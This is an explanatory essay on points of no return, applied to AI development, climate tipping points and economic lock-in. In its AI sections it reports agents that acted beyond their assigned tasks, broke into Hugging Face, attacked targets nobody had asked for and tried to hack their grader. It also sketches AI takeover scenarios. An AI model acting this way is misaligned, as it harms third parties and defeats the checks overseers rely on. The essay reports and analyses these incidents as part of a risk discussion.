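# Defining and detecting points of no return in AI development

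## What is a point of no return, and why look for one in AI development?

A point of no return is the time after which no available intervention can bring about the desired outcome with an acceptable probability. It usually comes before the feared harm, sometimes long before.

A driver sets out on an empty desert road with enough fuel for 60 kilometres. She passes a filling station at kilometre 10 without stopping, and the next one is at kilometre 90. The harm happens at kilometre 60, when her engine dies, but her last chance to prevent it is at kilometre 35, where she has just enough fuel to drive the 25 kilometres back to the station. Nothing on the road marks that point. At kilometre 36 the engine runs as smoothly as before, and the gauge still shows 40% of the fuel she started with.

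The figure of 35 depends on what she has with her and what she wants. A spare can with enough fuel for 20 kilometres moves the point to kilometre 45. A passing motorist might sell her some fuel at kilometre 50, and whether that possibility counts depends on how much risk she will accept. If she only wants to get home alive and has a working phone, she may never pass a point of no return. Anyone trying to locate one therefore has to specify first which outcome they want, what a specific group of people could do to achieve it, and what odds they would accept.

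### Kokotajlo's essay on the date of AI takeover

The AI forecasting researcher Daniel Kokotajlo brought this distinction into the discussion of AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability) in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020). The essay, posted on the web forum LessWrong, grew out of conversations about careers. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has a reason to avoid plans that take a long time to produce results, because the results may come too late. Kokotajlo thinks the day to plan around is when people working on the problem "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", rather than the more obvious choice, the day when AI systems hold political power, order humans about and monopolise violence. People could lose that ability years before the milestones that forecasters like to track, such as world output doubling in four years, or the deployment of a superhuman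 artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do more or less any intellectual task).

Suppose, for example, that AI systems take control in 2045, but nobody could have prevented it after 2035. A researcher who starts a twelve-year project in 2026 would finish seven years before the takeover, but three years too late to help prevent it.

Kokotajlo describes three situations in which it is already too late although no AI holds power. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AGI that can act on its own, and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make its goals match what its makers intend. Other developers will soon finish their own versions and release them unaligned, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system could oppose the ones they release. The conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo considers it already too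 late to prevent.

In another situation, weak, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and begin to speed it up. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe, and they make so much money that any proposal to slow them down, or to keep them out of positions of power, meets too much political opposition to succeed. The people who wanted to prevent this can see in hindsight that they should have done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was still weak.

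The remaining situation requires AI to be good only at persuasion. In it, factions with more money and data, and therefore better persuasion tools, have made public life so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take AI risk seriously. Or the damage is to the community of people who worry about AI risk, which has fallen apart or become worse at finding the truth.

Only the boxed AGI scenario requires a very powerful system. In the others, a test of AI capability could give no warning of an approaching point of no return, such as when profits were being used to buy political protection or the public could no longer hold a shared discussion. The scenarios are illustrations, not evidence that any of this will happen. Kokotajlo attaches no probabilities to them and does not explain how people inside one would recognise it.

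Kokotajlo's definition also shifts during the essay. By the end, the point of no return is the date on which "we" have significantly less influence over the future than before. That condition is easier to meet, because a group can lose half its influence and still have enough to change the result. The "we" is also a small community, and a government might keep strong influence long after that community had lost its own. Kokotajlo grants that influence could decline over several years and that the decline may have already begun. Critics take this further and object that no such point exists.

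Kokotajlo credits much the same idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, who works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In the remark Kokotajlo quotes, Ord advised concentrating on "the time of action", when someone can still do something about such a catastrophe, and not on the time of the event. His example was climate change, whose effects are so delayed that people could pass the point of no return well before they felt the damage. The climate comparison was therefore part of the idea when it entered discussions of AI timelines.

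Points of no return are hard to date. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world and that the evidence is too thin to settle the question. The date of a point of no return must be at least as uncertain, because it also depends on what people could have done.

### How companies make and run AI models

The dispute over whether anyone can still correct AI development turns on some basic facts about how the technology works.

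An AI model today consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. To train a model, developers start with more or less random weights and adjust them step by step, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model's outputs score well. Training uses large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the total amount of calculation involved is called training compute. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task, and a single use takes a tiny fraction of the calculation that training did. A model running as an agent takes actions on its own, such as writing and executing code or operating a website, instead of only producing text for a person to read.

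Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Their developers usually keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can alter or withdraw a model. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy of such an open-weight model and enough hardware can run or modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build their successors. If each generation speeds up the making of the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei points out that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Automated research matters for the timing of a point of no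 return because it could shorten the technical steps without shortening political ones, such as passing laws.

### The warnings of September 2026

The question reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a summer of incidents. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed in July that some of their models had acted beyond their assigned tasks. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

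On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years in the industry, most of them at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his argument. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazard but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The percentage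 is a personal estimate. His admission about the plan is arguably more informative, since he is in a position to know.

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

The day after the resignation, TIME published *AI Is at a Turning Point* by Yoshua Bengio (2026), a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies current AI systems. Bengio described the recent security incidents as "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control". In an interview the following week, he compared the problem to nuclear weapons and said that society needs time to put institutions in place (*'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, RTL Today, 2026). That same week, President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

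On 12 September, between Bengio's two statements, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios that morning in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. Amodei gives two reasons for a change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second is that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

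Amodei's range of six to twelve months is a forecast of when the harm becomes possible, not a deadline for action. The near end falls in March 2027. The last day for preventing such an attack comes earlier, by however long it takes to build and install safeguards, which Amodei does not estimate. He does say that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The capability needed for the botnet need not match those critical levels. Still, since he wants one or two more years and expects serious trouble in six to twelve months, he has an obvious reason to ask for an immediate slowdown.

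The forecast rests on one incident and a judgement about the speed of progress. It could be wrong in either direction.

None of the three men said that a point of no return had passed or gave a date for one. The press used a related phrase, as in Perrigo's (2026) TIME cover story, *The AI Tipping Point*. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which change in part of a system sustains itself. People may still be able to reverse such a change after it becomes self-sustaining, so a system can pass a tipping point before it reaches a point of no return.

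### Stopping, slowing and steering

People who agree that AI development must change course can want different things. Some want to stop it, so that developers don't train more capable models, at least for a while. Others want to slow it, so that capabilities keep improving but safety work and law have time to catch up. Others want to steer it by changing what developers build, what safeguards they use, and who has authority over the work, regardless of speed.

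Coxon came closest to calling for a halt to AI development. In a post quoted by paddo, he said that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Bengio's proposals in September were mostly about steering development. He called for treaties and democratic safeguards, and his non-profit LawZero, which had just received 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, aims to build a different kind of advanced AI that is safe by design.

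Amodei wants to slow AI development and steer it. The September plan has three parts. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei says explicitly that none of this means halting training. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones, which implies that a delay is useful only when researchers have something to study during it.

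Amodei (2026) went further in November, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The essay also proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

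If Amodei is right that stopping AI development is infeasible, the point of no return for stopping may already have passed, while the points for slowing and steering are still ahead. A reader who agrees with him about feasibility but believes that only a halt would be safe must conclude that it is too late. The two can agree about what is still possible and yet place the point of no return years apart, because they disagree about which outcomes are acceptable.

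The answer depends just as much on who is acting. Anthropic can stop its own work but not OpenAI's, which is the trap that Coxon described. No company can bring about a halt alone, but all of them together might be able to, as might a government that could bind them by law. "Infeasible" can also mean either that a government lacks the power to act or that it has the power and will not use it. A president who regards the warnings as hoaxes is an obstacle of the second kind, which elections can remove.

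Three bodies of work can help make such claims exact. Climate scientists study ice sheets and other parts of the climate that may keep changing after the pressure on them eases. Economists study path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. They also study the lock-in that can follow, when a state persists because leaving it is costly, blocked or unwanted by those who could leave it. AI safety writers focus mostly on the loss of human control. All three groups use the language of irreversibility, but it is far from obvious that they mean the same thing by it.

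Even an exact definition of a point of no return would be of little use if people could apply it only afterwards. Geoffrey Irving (2026) fears something close to this in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, and he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Would anything measurable change early enough for people to notice it, agree on what it meant, decide and act while correction was still possible? Amodei has compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

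## How does climate science define a point of no return?

Climate scientists write mostly about tipping points, and only a few have defined a point of no return. Timothy Lenton and colleagues formally defined the tipping point in 2008. They were studying "tipping elements", parts of the climate system at least about 1,000 kilometres across that a small push might shift into a different state. Their definition starts from one quantity that acts on such a part, such as global temperature. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* restates the tipping point as the critical value of that quantity beyond which a tiny further change produces a large change in the system.

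That leaves open how fast the large change happens and whether anyone could undo it. Global Tipping Points (2023), from a research collaboration led from the University of Exeter, starts its definition with the mechanism. A tipping point occurs when "change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold", with effects that are substantial, widespread, "frequently abrupt and often irreversible". The group uses "frequently" and "often" because it also counts slow or reversible changes as tipping.

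*The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates showing that the term "tipping point" covers very different changes. The best estimate for the Greenland ice sheet is a threshold of 1.5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, followed by about 10,000 years of melting. For warm-water coral reefs, the best estimate is a threshold of 1.2 °C and a change that takes 10 years. For the boreal forests of the far north, it is 4 °C and a century, and the forest can generally grow back over some centuries.

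*The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats fast and slow systems differently. According to its chapter on physical risks, *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, a slow system can tolerate a temporary crossing of its tipping point, while even a short crossing endangers a fast one.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines irreversibility separately and always relative to a timescale. A change is irreversible on a given timescale if natural processes would take substantially longer than that to undo it. A forest that needs 300 years to regrow is therefore irreversibly lost for someone planning to 2100 but recoverable for someone planning to 3000. *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points* instead compares the recovery time with the time the damage took.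 By that test, the loss of a reef that died in one summer and grew back in fifteen years would count as hard to reverse, although most people would live to see the reef return. The IPCC's definition also covers only natural recovery, not anything people might do to help.

### A worked example of hysteresis

A single equation can show how a system passes a threshold and remains recoverable for a while:

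dx/dt = p + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, p is the outside pressure on it, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. For an ice sheet, p is warming, x near −1 means the ice is present, and x near +1 means it has melted to bare rock.

The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero, which for p = 0 happens at x = −1, 0 and +1. If x starts slightly above 0, the right-hand side is positive and x climbs to +1, while if x starts slightly below 0, it falls to −1. So ice and bare rock are both stable states, and x = 0 is the boundary between them.

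As p rises slowly, the ice state moves up from −1 and the watershed moves down towards it. They meet at x = −0.58, when p reaches the system's tipping point of about 0.385 (this is the highest value that x³ − x takes between −1 and 0). Beyond that value both disappear, and x moves towards the only resting place left, at about 1.15 on the bare-rock side.

Once x has reached the bare-rock state, lowering p to 0.38, or even to 0, does not bring the ice back. The bare-rock state persists until p falls below about −0.385. This is called hysteresis, which means that returning the pressure to its old value does not return the system to its old state. When p is between −0.385 and 0.385, the system can be in either state, depending on its history.

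*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* describes the same behaviour in real tipping elements, where returning the pressure to its pre-industrial value will often not reverse the change. Mendez and Farazmand (2020), in *Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios*, illustrate this with a very simple model of global temperature. The model has two stable temperatures whenever the concentration of carbon dioxide is between 378 and 479 parts per million (ppm), and it starts at the cooler one, at 410 ppm. If the concentration passes 479 ppm, the temperature jumps by about 6 °C. To undo the jump, the concentration would have to fall below 378 ppm, which is lower than its starting value. The size of the jump depends on a crude treatment of melting ice and is not a forecast.

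### Hansen's tipping level and point of no return

*Target Atmospheric CO2* (Hansen, Sato et al., 2008) separates two ideas that people tend to merge under the phrase "tipping point". It defines a tipping level as the amount of climate forcing that will produce a particular consequence if it lasts long enough. Forcing is an imposed change in the planet's energy balance, such as the one that extra carbon dioxide causes. The paper defines a point of no return as "a climate state beyond which the consequence is inevitable", even if the forcing then falls.

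In the equation, the tipping level is p = 0.385. Suppose p jumps from 0 to 0.4. If it stays there, the ice will be lost, but x takes about 17 units of time to move from −1 to 0, and nearly 15 of those to reach −0.4. Returning p to 0 at any time before x reaches 0 saves the ice, because x is still below the watershed and slides back to −1. If p returns to 0 after x has passed 0, x continues to +1 anyway. The point of no return is therefore x = 0, which is reached about 17 units of time after p passes the tipping level. With p at 0.5, the delay is about 5 units.

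The watershed's value of 0 also depends on how far people can lower p. If they can lower it only to 0.2, the watershed sits at −0.21 and the point of no return comes sooner. If they can lower it to −0.3, the watershed sits at 0.34 and the point of no return comes later. If they can push p below −0.385 and hold it there, x comes back from anywhere, so there is no point of no return. (Mathematicians call the set of states from which rescue is still possible a capture basin.) Hansen and colleagues write only that forcings "are reduced", so their definition is incomplete until someone specifies by how much.

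In 2008, when the air held 385 ppm of carbon dioxide, "Target Atmospheric CO2: Where Should Humanity Aim?" argued for a target of 350 ppm at most. The concentration was already above the level the paper considered safe in the long run, but the paper did not conclude that it was too late. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, which permits an overshoot as long as the forcing falls back before the ice begins an irreversible retreat. In one scenario, phasing out coal emissions by 2030 and storing carbon in forests and soils brought the concentration below 350 ppm late this century, after about a hundred years above it. The paper judged that an overshoot lasting centuries would warm the deep ocean so much that recovery without dramatic effects would become unlikely.

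Hansen and colleagues (2008) considered the tipping level much easier to estimate than the point of no return. The geological record shows how the climate settled under past levels of forcing. From it, they estimated that Antarctica froze over when carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. No such record shows exactly when a retreating ice sheet can no longer be saved. That depends on how ice breaks up and flows, and the models of the time simulated those processes as slower than they really are.

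### How far and how long a threshold can be overshot

Mathematicians have since worked out how much overshoot a system can survive. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, asked what happens if the pressure crosses the threshold, peaks and turns back. They found that the system escapes tipping if

d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is the largest excess over the threshold and t is the time spent above it. The constant d describes the system: it is the square of the rate at which the system recovers from small knocks near the threshold, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold.

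For the equation above, d is about 6.9, so R × t² has to stay below about 2.3. If the excess peaks at 0.01, the system can spend about 15 units of time above the threshold. If it peaks at 0.04, the limit is about 8, because quadrupling the excess halves the safe time. The rule is an approximation for small, gradual overshoots. With random disturbances, there is a probability of tipping rather than a sharp limit, and a system can tip even if the pressure never reaches the threshold.

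*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) then applied the rule to simple models of an ice cap, the Amazon rainforest, the Indian monsoon and the Atlantic circulation. In the scenarios it tested, global warming peaks and then settles at 1.5 °C. In one, warming peaks at 3.5 °C and takes 350 years to settle. The ice cap melts away, but the forest survives because its threshold is higher and the warming never reaches it. In another, warming peaks at 5 °C but settles within 120 years. The forest dies back, but the ice cap survives because the warming is too brief for it to respond.

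Ritchie and colleagues concluded that for a slow system the point of no return lies beyond the threshold. How far beyond depends on how quickly the system responds, how fast people can reverse the warming, and the temperature at which warming settles. In their model, the ice cap has a threshold of 2 °C but survives a peak of 3 °C if warming returns to 1.5 °C within 400 years. For the monsoon and the rainforest, warming would have to be reversed within a few decades at most, and possibly within years.

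The researchers set the thresholds in these toy models by hand, and cooling the planet from 5 °C to 1.5 °C in a century may be impossible with any technology. In their 2026 review, Ritchie and colleagues report that realistic paths back to 1.5 °C by 2100 cannot peak above about 1.8 °C, because people can remove only so much carbon dioxide from the air. Current policies would lead to about 2.6 °C. The models therefore allow many overshoots that no government could end in time.

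The 2026 review also applies the inverse-square law the wrong way round in an example. For a system that can safely spend 100 years above its threshold with a peak excess of 0.1 °C, the review gives a safe time of 25 years if the peak is 0.2 °C. Under the law, doubling the time cuts the permitted excess to a quarter, so doubling the excess reduces the safe time only to about 71 years.

Two complications make the safe zone harder to map. First, some systems tip because the pressure changes too quickly, before it reaches any threshold, so a short, sharp overshoot can be more dangerous than a long, gentle one. Second, systems affect each other. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) models a slow system, governed by a close relative of the worked equation, linked to a faster one. As the slow system tipped, it temporarily added pressure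 to the fast one. With a weak link, the fast system never crossed its threshold. With a stronger link it crossed and recovered, and with a still stronger link it tipped. Monitoring only the outside pressure on the fast system would not have revealed the cause.

### The latest year in which action can still meet a target

Governments have set temperature targets, and the practical problem is when to start cutting emissions to meet them. Van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, wrote that there was no good quantitative measure of when it becomes too late to start, and proposed one. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, judged the 2017 models too idealised to give usable dates and built a better model.

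One definition in climate science has three inputs: a limit on warming in 2100, the required probability of staying below it, and how fast emissions fall once action begins. The point of no return is the first year in which starting that action would be too late to stay below the limit with that probability.

To convert emissions into temperature, the model first calculates how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, using the average behaviour of many carbon-cycle models. Some of each year's emissions leave the air within a few years, some take decades or centuries, and about a fifth stays permanently. The model then calculates the forcing, which rises with the logarithm of the concentration, and multiplies it by 1.48 to account for other greenhouse gases. Finally, it converts forcing into temperature using the response of large climate models to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide.

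Finally, they add random variation, tuned so that the spread of results matches that among those large models. A 67% probability means that 67 of every 100 runs end the century below the limit. These probabilities depend on treating each climate model as an equally likely version of the future, a convenient assumption that is hard to test.

On the policy side, emissions grow by 1% a year until action starts. From then on the share of renewable energy, 14% in 2015, rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year until it reaches 100%. At 2 points a year that takes 43 years, and at 5 points about 17. For a limit of 2 °C, the points of no return are:

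| Action taken | 50% probability | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share rises 2 points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Renewable share rises 5 points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| All emissions end at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

Removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale in the second half of the century (large negative emissions) delays the date from 2035 to 2042.

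This model has no tipping point. Temperature responds smoothly to forcing, and no warming in it is self-sustaining. The target becomes unreachable because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long and because people can replace fossil fuels only so quickly. Each row of the table uses the same physics, yet at 67% probability the point of no return comes sixteen years later for the fastest programme than for the slowest. Accepting a one-in-three risk of failure instead of one in twenty delays it by another thirteen years at the slowest pace. The point of no return therefore depends on how fast people can act and how much risk they accept, as it does for the driver on the desert road.

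These dates can mislead when quoted without their assumptions. Aengenheyster and colleagues describe an earlier calculation by Stocker that put the 2 °C target out of reach after 2017 if emissions fell by 5% a year, but it defined action differently and did not account for risk. Even the slowest programme in the table is ambitious, since the renewable share had risen by less than half a percentage point in the ten years to 2015. The model leaves out feedbacks that would speed up warming, and it counts only the temperature in 2100, so a path that exceeds 2 °C in 2070 and comes back down by 2100 still meets the target. According to the abstract, the dates are uncertain by at most a few years. This seems to understate the uncertainty, because an error of 10% or less in the scaling factor for other gases shifts the 2 °C date by six to eight years.

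These results were published in 2018 and are based on the emissions and energy mix of 2015. Since then the 95% date for the slowest programme has passed, and the 90% date falls this year. A 95% chance would now require a faster programme, which according to the model must start by 2032. For a 67% chance of meeting the 1.5 °C target, the slowest programme had to start in 2018. Ending all emissions at once would preserve that chance if it happened by 2034, but nobody has the power to do it. By 2026, Ritchie and colleagues considered it almost inevitable that warming would exceed 1.5 °C at least temporarily, probably within ten years. The current path towards 2.6 °C also suggests that nothing like the slowest programme is under way. The remaining dates would need to be recalculated with the emissions of the past decade before anyone could rely on them.

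### Coral reefs and the argument over the term

Warm-water coral reefs are the first tipping element for which scientists report that warming has passed the central estimate of the tipping point. The 2025 Global Tipping Points report puts that estimate at 1.2 °C. The plausible range runs from 1.0 to 1.5 °C, so the true threshold may still lie slightly ahead. The report describes the bleaching of 2023–25, in which overheated corals lost the algae that feed them, as the worst on record.

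Passing it does not mean the reefs are gone. A reef counts as collapsed when it has too little living coral, typically under 10% cover, to support its usual range of species and has failed to recover for a decade or more. Still, the 2026 review estimates a greater than 99% chance that reefs will tip if warming settles at 1.5 °C. Earlier studies projected that 70–90% of reefs would disappear at that temperature and 99% at 2 °C.

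For coral reefs, the gap between the tipping point and the point of no return is probably very small. Reefs respond to warming within about ten years, while even optimistic paths take most of the century to bring warming back from 1.8 °C to 1.5 °C, so no available intervention on global temperature is fast enough to save most of them. The point of no return for saving some reefs may still be ahead. Some corals tolerate heat, some reefs lie in cooler refuges from which others could regrow, and local authorities can reduce pollution and overfishing before global temperatures fall.

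Scientists worry about how the public understands the term "tipping point". Grant Allen, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Manchester, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review of climate tipping points* that people often take it to mean a sudden point of no return, and that the overshoot results of 2021 show this may be inaccurate. Peter Cox, one of the researchers behind those results, told Mongabay in *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that reports of looming tipping points may make some people lose heart, although "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Steven Lade, who was not an author of the study, feared instead that readers might conclude that nobody needs to act for another century.

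Neither man offered evidence about how readers respond. Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, is a good example for the critics. The 2026 review lists it with a tipping point of 1.5 °C, then explains that it probably has no single global threshold, because it thaws in many local steps with every increment of warming. A reader who saw only the list could easily conclude that permafrost is safe at 1.4 °C.

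## How do economists define lock-in and irreversible choice?

An economy stays in a new state mostly because of other people's choices, whereas in the climate equation physics keeps the system there. A government can persuade, pay or order people to choose differently, so whether an economic change is irreversible depends partly on how much it would cost to reverse.

Some economists study path dependence, asking how a society gets stuck with something, such as a keyboard layout or an energy system, and what it would take to switch. Others ask whether to take an irreversible step now, given the value of keeping the choice open until people know more, which they call option value.

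### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the standard economic model of lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each makes a permanent choice on arrival. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody can predict their order of arrival. Each technology becomes more valuable to newcomers as more people adopt it, because use improves it or a large group of users is an advantage in itself. Economists call this increasing returns.

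Suppose each person values their preferred technology, A or B, at 10 more than the other when nobody has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. If A leads by 12 adopters, that lead is worth 6, so someone who prefers B still chooses B. A lead of 20 cancels the preference. Once A leads by more than 20, everyone chooses A, including people who prefer B. Every newcomer then adds to A's lead, and nothing inside the model can bring B back. The same happens in reverse if B leads by more than 20.

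Until then the lead follows a random walk, rising by one when the next arrival prefers A and falling by one when the next arrival prefers B, which are equally likely. With these numbers lock-in is certain to happen eventually and takes 441 adopters on average, but a chance early run of adopters who prefer the same option can cause it much sooner. A's chance of winning is 50% at the start, 74% once it leads by 10 and 98% once it leads by 20.

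Increasing returns are essential to this result. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), compares them with diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power is an example, because builders use up the best dam sites first. Under diminishing returns, newcomers favour whichever technology is behind, and the market ends up evenly split whatever the order of arrival.

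Arthur considers technology choice locked in when a very small, lasting change in one technology's value would no longer alter anyone's choice. He therefore expected ordinary taxes and subsidies to fail after lock-in, though a large enough subsidy would still work. For example, suppose each person values their preferred technology 10 more than the other, before counting how many people use each. If A then leads by 100 adopters and that lead is worth 50, a person who prefers B needs a subsidy of 40 to choose B, and a person who prefers A needs 60.

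The cost rises quickly with delay. To cut A's lead from 100 to 20, a government has to pay 80 adopters in a row, at a total cost of about 2,420. If it waits until A leads by 200, the total is about 9,945, roughly four times as much. Even then, the government has only reopened the contest, and A would still win 98 times in 100 if the payments stopped there.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online mathematical appendix, calls the barrier at a lead of 20 "a point of no return". That is true only for a government with nothing to spend. A government with a budget of 5,000 can still reopen the market at a lead of 142, so its capture basin extends far beyond the barrier. A lead of 20 is closer to a tipping point, because the change sustains itself from there.

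Arthur also saw a practical difficulty for governments that want two technologies, such as road and rail freight, to coexist. Small subsidies to the lagging technology achieve nothing, while large ones can drive out the leader.

The model leaves out adopters who wait or consider what later adopters will do, and owners who promote their technologies. Returns in the model also rise without limit, and Arthur noted that both technologies may survive if returns level off.

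### QWERTY and the three degrees of path dependence

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. By the mid-1890s engineers had found ways around the jamming, but the industry was settling on QWERTY anyway.

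David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices needed typists who knew their machines' layout, so as more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave more offices reason to buy those machines. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

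David also believed the market had adopted an inferior keyboard layout. He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists switched to a layout that August Dvorak had designed in the 1930s, and their extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found a copy of the Navy report with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont, and describe it in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The experimenters measured the Dvorak group's progress from its first test to its last, but measured the QWERTY group's progress from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed over 25 days of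 training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. After that they improved more slowly than matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice persists, and it does no harm. A factory may use the same power system for decades because its owners weighed the long-term effects correctly at the start.
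- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be regrettable and costly to change, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
- **Third degree:** the choice is a mistake that people could have remedied. A better outcome was feasible, at a cost lower than the benefit, and they failed to bring it about.

Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it happens much, because someone could make money by fixing a remediable mistake. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes. The first adopter gets 10 from A or 4 from B. A's value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and B's rises by 3, so with 100 adopters A would be worth 20 and B 34. The first adopter still chooses A, and so does everyone after them. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B would pay people to start using it. With Arthur's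 figures, it would need to pay about 63 in total to the first 20 adopters. If it waited until 100 people had adopted A, it would need about 435.

This argument assumes that somebody knows all the payoffs in the table in advance. In *Path Dependence*, a review of the dispute, the economic historian Puffert points out that the cases David and Arthur cared about typically involve people who could not foresee the payoffs. He agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis that switching keyboards seems to cost more than it is worth. But he notes that they never answered David's account of how typing instruction helped QWERTY win, and that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

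The two sides also define lock-in differently. For David and Arthur, it is a stable state that may be too costly to leave. Liebowitz and Margolis use the term only when people know of a better option and could switch to it at moderate cost. By their standard, a society that has made a terrible choice is not locked in if undoing that choice would now cost too much.

The degrees of path dependence are most useful for locating a point of no return when each classification includes the date at which it applies. A choice can be an honest mistake when people make it and become a remediable one when the evidence arrives, if a remedy is still available. Liebowitz and Margolis count remedies that people missed in the past as well as those still open, although they note that only the open ones matter for practical policy.

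### Carbon lock-in

Arthur's adopters are individual buyers. In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh extended the idea of lock-in to institutions. He argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because technologies and the organisations around them developed together.

Unruh used the term "techno-institutional complex" for a technology together with the institutions that sustain it. With cars, for example, drivers want roads, fuel taxes pay for more of them, and better roads lead people to buy more cars. Universities train engineers to design engines, unions and trade associations defend the jobs, and ministries hire staff to keep the system running. Each of these groups has its own reasons to resist change, so a new technology may not displace the old one even if it is better and cheaper.

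This adds a political obstacle to the financial one in Arthur's model. A subsidy can compensate a buyer, but the government has to get it through a legislature where the incumbent industry has supporters. The same obstacle arises in Kokotajlo's scenario, in which profitable AI systems become too popular to restrain.

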